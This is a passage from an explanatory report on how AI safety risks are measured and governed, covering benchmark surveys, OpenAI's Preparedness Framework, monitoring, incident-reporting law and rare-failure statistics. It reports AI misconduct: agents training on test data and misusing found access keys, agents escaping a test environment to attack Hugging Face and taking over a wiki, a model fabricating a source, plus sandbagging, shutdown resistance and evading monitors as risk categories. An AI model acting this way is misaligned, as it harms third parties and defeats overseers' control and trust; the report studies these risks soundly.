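Solanke also argues that the best-known benchmarks cluster around risks that have long been tractable, while newer or more specialised ones cover several risks that matter more in real use. This is close to a claim of legibility bias, but the paper doesn't support it with a count of benchmarks by risk. It has stronger evidence that benchmarks use the same names for different measures. For example, a high refusal rate is good in benchmarks that use harmful requests but bad in OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless ones.

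A benchmark can also reveal problems it wasn't designed to measure. PostTrainBench measures whether agents can carry out post-training, a later stage of building a model. It also reports that agents trained on the test data and misused access keys they had found. A count that classified PostTrainBench by its stated purpose would miss this evidence of misalignment.

### What an alignment score measures

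*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, covers a wider range of tests. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences for work on language-model benchmarks, screened the results with an AI model, and had 29 experts check what remained. Of the 445 benchmarks left, 8.1% (about 36) concerned alignment and 18.5% concerned reasoning.

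These are shares of all language-model benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and medicine, so they can't be compared with the proportions from Yu and colleagues. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues found. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, so small differences between categories mean little.

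The review suggests that researchers also test things they can't measure well. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks as often having this problem. For example, researchers have built tests for "harmlessness" even though they disagree about what it means. Only 16% of all the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some problems that look well covered may therefore have many scores that nobody can interpret with confidence.

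### What companies and universities publish

Research papers show a different pattern from benchmarks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Keyword searches and an AI model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and an AI model put each into one of eight categories.

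Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems in deployed systems. They also searched titles and abstracts for subjects they considered high-risk in real use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects accounted for 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 6% of the universities', with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions. The totals include generative-AI papers that weren't about safety.

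Strauss and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint to the usual one about legibility bias. They think commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk have drawn companies towards speculative future dangers and away from harms that lawsuits have already made visible. They measured a change in subject matter, including growth in alignment research. Whether that change was a mistake depends on whether risks such as models secretly resisting control are more serious than risks such as chatbots giving bad medical advice.

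Even someone worried only about misalignment can't tell from the alignment total how much attention hidden problems receive, because the category includes work on making models more useful and less offensive as well as work on deception and power-seeking. It also includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But reward hacking is also a search term for behavioural risks, a neglected subject on which the companies had only six papers. The same paper could count towards the companies' growing field in one tally and a neglected field in the other. Strauss and colleagues also found a notable lack of company research on the safety of agents, though their data end before much of the recent growth in agent use.

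Limited access to data may explain some of the gap in research on deployed systems, a gap that also appears in the newer count in *Whose Safety?*. Companies hold the records of how people use their models, and outsiders rarely see them, so a university team that wants to study real failures may be unable to. Companies can study these failures without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. The data Strauss and colleagues used are also incomplete. A paper on training models to follow instructions, with 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, appears to be missing.

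### Coverage is not spending

None of these counts measures money, staff or computing power. Each gives every benchmark, question or paper the same weight, although they differ greatly in effort and influence. Li and colleagues report that ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate an agent's software tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations according to Solanke, but a catalogue counts it the same as a benchmark that nobody uses.

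Much safety work never becomes a benchmark or a paper. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, for example, would add one or two items at most to a count of publications. A company could spend most of its safety budget on hidden misalignment but publish mainly refusal tests, or publish several papers on deception while assigning almost all its staff to refusals.

The counts also don't measure importance or tractability, and nobody can judge how much attention a problem deserves without knowing both. A lopsided count of benchmarks could therefore be either sensible or biased, like the 80/20 split in favour of the visible problem in the staff-week example.

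Yu et al., Prandi et al. and Li et al. each used a different classification scheme, so their counts can't simply be combined and compared with a survey of how experts rank the importance of risks. Someone would first have to sort the benchmarks by the same list of risks that the experts ranked.

The counts are more useful for judging what a given set of tests could reveal. A developer that ran only the six benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' study would learn nothing about whether its model evades oversight. This would be true even if that risk turned out to deserve little attention.

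## What do laws and company safety rules ask to have measured?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI formally tracks only risks it can measure.

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and that harm must be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

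OpenAI sets a High and a Critical level for three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified those safeguards.

### The risks left for research

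Some dangers that don't meet all five conditions become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to study these and to work on tests for them, and it lists possible responses:

| Research category | What the model would do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
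| Sandbagging | Behave differently in tests than in real use, so that the results mislead | Find a test that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or plant weaknesses in safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand this if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
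| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone to build a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Four of OpenAI's five research categories are forms of misalignment or abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous. This is the best textual evidence for legibility bias in any company rule discussed here, but difficulty of measurement is only part of OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI writes that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards seem to fit the second description. For autonomy and replication, OpenAI's reason is that its accounts of how they would cause harm are not yet mature.

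OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in the research group because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Any senator can understand the danger, so the problem is legible even though it is hard to measure.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned instead to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to watch for violations after release. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and many of the remedies lay with society. It didn't cite difficulty of measurement, and the first version of the framework had already defined a Critical level for persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a need for action by society doesn't relieve OpenAI of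 responsibility. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

### What a model can do and what it will do

OpenAI's tracked categories cover a model's capabilities, but misalignment is about how the model uses them. OpenAI can use a test of hacking skill to estimate how much damage a misaligned model could cause, but not to determine whether the model is misaligned.

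If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement. OpenAI lists extending the requirement to all three categories as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

Capability is a reasonable trigger. A model that can't break into computer systems is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths through a cyberattack, however badly it behaves, and capability is much easier to test than intent. But cybersecurity capability is a poor guide to failures that need no hacking skill. The model described earlier could deliberately design second-rate safety experiments while scoring well below High in cybersecurity.

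When safeguards against misalignment are necessary, OpenAI can defend them by arguing that the model lacks the autonomy to cause the harm, that its access is too restricted, or that people and other AI systems will catch it in time. It can also argue that the model shares human values, in which case the framework calls for "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". This last argument relies partly on not having seen such behaviors, so its strength depends on how thoroughly they were searched for.

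### A low score can end the search

Before release, every model the framework covers goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These are automated tests of proxies, with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. For biological weapons, the tests measure a model's knowledge of each of five stages of making one, from the initial idea to the weapon's release.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. It can ask for a deep dive, which may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. But if the automated scores stay below the thresholds, it may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing more. The framework therefore allows open-ended inquiry but doesn't require it for every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an evaluation gap between test results and risk in real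 use. That gap matters a great deal here because a misleadingly low score can remove the reason to look further.

OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because its releases had become more frequent, and a laboratory study takes too long to repeat for each release. The framework also offers some protection against false reassurance, because OpenAI treats any one measurement of a capability as a lower bound and the committee must weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

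OpenAI has sometimes acted without a clear measurement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also imposed its strictest security rules on Astra, an unreleased model that preliminary evidence suggested might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It suspended many training and testing jobs until the jobs met those rules. But OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity capability, so the case doesn't show how it would respond to similar doubt about sandbagging.

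### What changed after August 2026

Astra was one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

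OpenAI's new rules focus more on observing models than on scoring them. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and whole trajectory. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

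These rules go well beyond the April 2025 text, but they still focus on misconduct that OpenAI can name: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that deliberately did mediocre work might go undetected.

OpenAI also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. Its news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, carried nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026, but none was a new version. In September, the company published guidelines for the safety cases it thinks should precede major training runs, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the guidelines. Until a revision appears, the Preparedness Framework apparently still requires tracked risks to be measurable.

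### Risks that the law names anyway

In the European Union, the main text on testing is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both the Code and SB 53.

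That document covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework covers disasters that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while this document also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

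OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own list of risks, but included it in the document it wrote for regulators. This counts against the idea that rules cover only what people can measure. However, OpenAI treats the four risks very unequally. For cyberattacks, it describes three tiers of capability and calls them "measurable thresholds for decision-making". For manipulation, it gives no tiers and says only briefly that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and a real audience, which are absent when testers question a model. The law led OpenAI to name the risk of manipulation but did not give it a way to measure its size.

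Loss of control does have three tiers, but OpenAI calls them exploratory too, apart from the part about AI improving itself. They are hard to use for a more basic reason:

- At the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up.
- At the middle tier, it can reliably escape detection by several methods, including monitors that read its reasoning.
- At the top tier, it is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

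Testers can measure a model's ability to deceive by telling it to hide a flaw in a program and counting how often reviewers miss it, but a model that does well may never deceive anyone unasked. OpenAI defines its top tier by the absence of reliable alarms, so it could learn almost nothing from a lack of alarms at that tier.

The Code also works against legibility bias by requiring developers who sign it to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviour. The count by Yu and colleagues showed that benchmark writers have mostly not done this kind of work, and developers can't meet this requirement just by running the exam-style tests that Prandi and colleagues compared with the Code's list of risks. OpenAI's document mentions red-teaming, expert consultation and outside evaluations as additional evidence, any of which could be open-ended.

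The Code also applies after release. METR (2025), which tests AI models and advises on safety policy, published a template for company frameworks that links to the Code and has headings for monitoring after release, independent outside assessors and readiness for serious incidents.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Regulators need to know which models these duties cover before anyone has tested the models. Both the EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times that, at 10²⁶.

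A common approximation shows what these numbers mean:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to trigger the EU's presumption but well below California's threshold.

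A developer can calculate this compute figure before training starts, and an official can apply it without any theory of what makes a model dangerous. But it is only a loose proxy for capability. If a company finds a method that achieves the same result with half the compute, the model above drops below the EU's threshold without becoming any safer. The figure also doesn't measure misalignment, which is less of a fault than it seems, because the threshold only determines which developers have to look for problems. It does harm when a dangerous model falls below it, because the developer may then have no duty to look. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use a compute threshold, and it covers agents that the company uses only internally if they are a substantial advance in capability.

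OpenAI has since proposed a different number. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base these limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

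perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

Unlike compute, perplexity describes the finished model. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. Under the proposal, perplexity, which is easy to calculate, would determine when a company had to meet further requirements. OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the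 models, which is much harder to determine.

### Incidents that have to be noticed

Incident-reporting rules can cover misalignment without requiring a benchmark score. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is almost exactly what this report means by misalignment. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

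Incident rules can apply to a deception only once somebody has found it. OpenAI says it might learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators, the press or activity reviews. A successful deception could escape all of these. Incident rules therefore help most with misalignment that is rare but obvious on inspection.

What companies disclose also depends on what they count as an incident. OpenAI told reporters that it hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of the German wiki because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a voluntary disclosure scheme that covers misalignment even when it falls short of a security breach. Researchers report their findings to senior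 safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one of the first cases, in which a model that couldn't find the information it needed uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source.

The first six reports describe single cases, and OpenAI warned that they don't show how common misalignment is, according to The Business Times. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. These criteria would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing case, but they could exclude odd behaviour that fits no category.

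The main texts combine scores, inquiry and observation in different proportions:

| Text | Thresholds and scores | Open-ended inquiry | Monitoring and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical levels for three capabilities | Deep dives if the committee asks for them | Monitoring as one possible safeguard |
| EU Code | Evaluations for named systemic risks | Required | Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents |
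| California's SB 53 | Compute decides which models count | Largely left to the company's own framework | Reports of critical incidents, including deception of the developer |
| OpenAI's disclosure scheme | None | Investigation of reported cases | Public reports, chosen by senior staff |

The bias in these texts is clearest in the responses they require. OpenAI's rules require safeguards once the company decides that a model has reached High in cybersecurity. They set no comparable level for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its responses to signs of sandbagging only as potential. The EU, California and OpenAI all include hard-to-measure risks in their texts, but leave people more discretion over what to do about them.

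### From the page to the courtroom

OpenAI largely enforces the Preparedness Framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

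SB 53 goes further and lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The state's most prominent action so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, has a different legal basis. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

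Bonta's complaint is about poor monitoring and misleading promises, not a failed benchmark. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state has yet to prove these allegations. If they are true, unmeasured misalignment can have legal consequences, though it took a break-in at another company to bring this case to court.

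According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he considers risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

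## Why can a clean test result miss a rare failure?

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can stop looking for danger when a model scores low on automated tests, and a regulator who reads a report with no failures may stop there too. How much a clean result should reassure either of them depends first on the number of trials.

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that all n trials come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as implausible if it would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is then the solution of

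(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a thousand clean trials rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. The 95% describes the method's reliability. A model with a failure rate above the bound would pass all thousand trials less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model fails less than 0.3% of the time also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

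Suppose a chatbot falsely reports finishing a task once in a million conversations. The chance that a test of a thousand conversations shows the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. In a billion conversations, the fault would occur about a thousand times.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that a one-in-a-million fault would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
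| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 10% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 95% |

A developer could run three million short prompts through a model and have software score the replies, but could not feasibly run three million trials of a task that takes an agent several hours.

### How far a clean result should move opinion

The rule of three gives a limit, but an official deciding on a release may want to know how much a clean result should change her mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two possible failure rates. The paper is a preprint from the research group of a security company, APIsec, but a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the worse rate by

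((1 − worse rate) / (1 − better rate))ⁿ

Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, and compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the model passes every prompt, the odds that it has the higher rate are multiplied by (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. An official who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower her probability for the higher one from 50% to 44%. She would be right not to lower it further, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

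By the same formula, a modest test is very informative about common harms. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the multiplier falls to 0.07, and the official's probability for the worse rate drops from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore thinks critics who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected. To cut the odds of the worse rate tenfold, when the alternative is half that rate, testers need 458 clean prompts if the worse rate is 1%, 46,049 if it is 0.01%, and about 4.6 million if it is one in a million.

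At a rate of 1%, testers should expect about five harmful replies in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for a lower rate, as Kaur's own formulas show. This makes her comparison at that rate, in which a clean run is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply, less reassuring than it sounds. At 0.1%, a single harmful reply is evidence against the model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run.

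The calculation also shows why a skilled search can be more informative than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, at a failure rate of 0.1%, to lower the odds as much. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur uses these success rates as illustrations. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a company would have to try the campaign on a model that certainly has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. She also warns that if an expert makes a hundred attempts and adapts each one to the last reply,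 the whole campaign should be counted as one trial rather than a hundred.

### Prompts that fail together

Ordinary prompts are often not independent either. Benchmark writers commonly start from a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the next one safely too. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

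Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. A thousand prompts built from 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts. The highest plausible failure rate after a clean run is then roughly 1%, instead of the 0.3% for a thousand independent prompts. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends that published bounds come from a statistical model of the clustering.

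In a 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, Anthropic said it tested 328 prompts and found four that drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. It had collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

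### Forecasting from near misses

A pass/fail record also omits the probability of failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may comply with a request it refused before. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

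An AI judge scored those replies, and even rare errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests when it scored another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Testers can learn from requests that haven't failed yet if those requests have a measurable chance of failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such requests to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

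They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Sampling thousands of replies per query takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they instead pick one specific harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model would produce it, which takes a single pass through the model.

Jones and colleagues then keep only the ten highest probabilities, since the worst queries account for much of the risk in a large deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, implies that the top end of many distributions follows one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume the Gumbel distribution and convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under this assumption, the highest score they can expect rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

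The last step is to extend that line beyond the test. With invented numbers, suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
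|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the thousand test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Using the forecast, the developer could still predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts. The developer can also use the same line to estimate how many queries will exceed a chosen risk, or the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

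The researchers tested the forecasts by having a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from small samples and compared them with the results for the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts for the worst query, including those from samples as small as 100, 72% came within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

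They also tested the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They took samples in which no instruction had made the model favour the misaligned answer and used them to forecast how common such instructions would be in a larger set. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. This is useful evidence that the method can anticipate misalignment before anyone has seen it, although a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

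All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both from the same pool. They suggest that developers could approximate this with records of past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers change their methods and that users find new uses for a model. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, so extrapolating to billions of queries assumes that the pattern holds well beyond the range they checked.

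### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Several methods published in 2026 estimate the probability of a rare output. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect replies from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are harmful, and each is 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimate for the original model is 20/100 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000. By the rule of three, testing the original model directly would take about 150,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

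In their experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts. When another model rephrased the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimate rose to 19%. So a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users phrase the same question differently.

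They could not directly check their smallest estimates. They put Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply to another question at five in a trillion, but their reference figures came from 10,000 direct samples. Even if none of those replies were harmful, they would show only that the rate was below 0.03%.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. It starts many replies from the original model, pauses them at intervals, copies the partial replies that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate remains correct on average. In three categories of harmful request, the method's errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. However, these failures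 weren't very rare, occurring at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

The researchers also tested a small story-writing model that produced toxic stories about once in 80,000 attempts. Their best average estimate came within 1% of the reference figure, but that figure was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it could easily be off by a quarter. Results varied between runs by more than the size of the estimate, so a developer who ran the method once might get a very misleading number.

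A more distinctive advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, two methods that had focused on the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while their own method's estimate stayed within 15% of it.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest checks on extremely rare outputs. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights until the failure becomes common, then correct for the change as Angell and colleagues do. They tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. But the rarest events were things like particular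 words appearing, which a program can recognise without judgement. Yang and colleagues also caution that a stable-looking sample can't rule out another route to the failure that the altered model rarely takes. An estimate that misses such a route will usually be too low.

Methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure can also miss it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how often random inputs make a small model choose a given word as its next output. For the rarest words, methods that search for inputs producing the word often find none and give an estimate of zero, which is as misleading as a clean test. Another method tends to give estimates that are too high. They show that the choice between methods depends on how harmful each error would be, so a tester worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the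 one that overestimates.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate how often safeguards will fail across a whole population of users, given an assumed share of attackers. Their estimates were off by 2.6% on average, although the reference figures used for comparison were uncertain by about 28%. They also prove a limit on how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true rate, but a safety tester would have more use for a limit on how far the estimate is likely to fall below that rate.

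| Method | What it estimates | Rarest case with an independent check | What testers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful replies to one request | About 1 in 10,000 | The model's weights and a judge |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful replies to one request | About 1 in 80,000 | Access to the model's internal activity and a scoring rule |
| Yang and colleagues | A specified output from one prompt | 1 in a billion | The model's weights and a signal that correlates with the failure |
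| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs that trigger one chosen word | 1 in a billion | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Wang and colleagues | Safeguard failures across all users | 1 attacker per 1,000 users | Labelled examples of failures |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model can't use most of these methods. So far, they also provide little evidence about failures that build up over long tasks. Angell and colleagues, for example, tested only single replies.

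### What more trials can't fix

Suppose the chatbot falsely reports finishing a task only when a user has pasted in a spreadsheet with a broken formula. One real conversation in 10,000 involves such a spreadsheet, and the chatbot fails in 1% of those, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. If the test includes no such spreadsheets, even a billion trials will show no failures. Testing 300 conversations with broken spreadsheets would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, but someone would first have to suspect that these spreadsheets cause it.

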